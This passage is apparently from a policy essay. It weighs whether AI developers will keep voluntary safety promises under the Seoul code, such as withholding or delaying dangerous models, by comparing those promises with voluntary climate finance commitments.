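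The prediction about restraint is the least certain because the climate evidence is mixed. Members of the Clean Energy Transition Partnership gave up much of their fossil fuel finance abroad after a voluntary promise, but Canada kept financing fossil fuels at home, where its own companies would have borne the loss. An AI developer that holds back also bears the loss itself, and may lose customers to a rival.

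Shorter delays are much more likely. A company that finds a serious fault in its own tests has ordinary commercial reasons to spend a few weeks correcting it, and it may sell a dangerous model only to selected customers instead of withholding it. Neither would refute the prediction. Downs and colleagues also note that new technology and changing prices can make deep promises easier to keep, and cheaper safeguards could do this for AI by shortening the delay. The prediction can cover only models that outsiders know about. If a company abandoned a dangerous model during training, it would have kept the hardest promise in the Seoul code, but outsiders would probably not find out.
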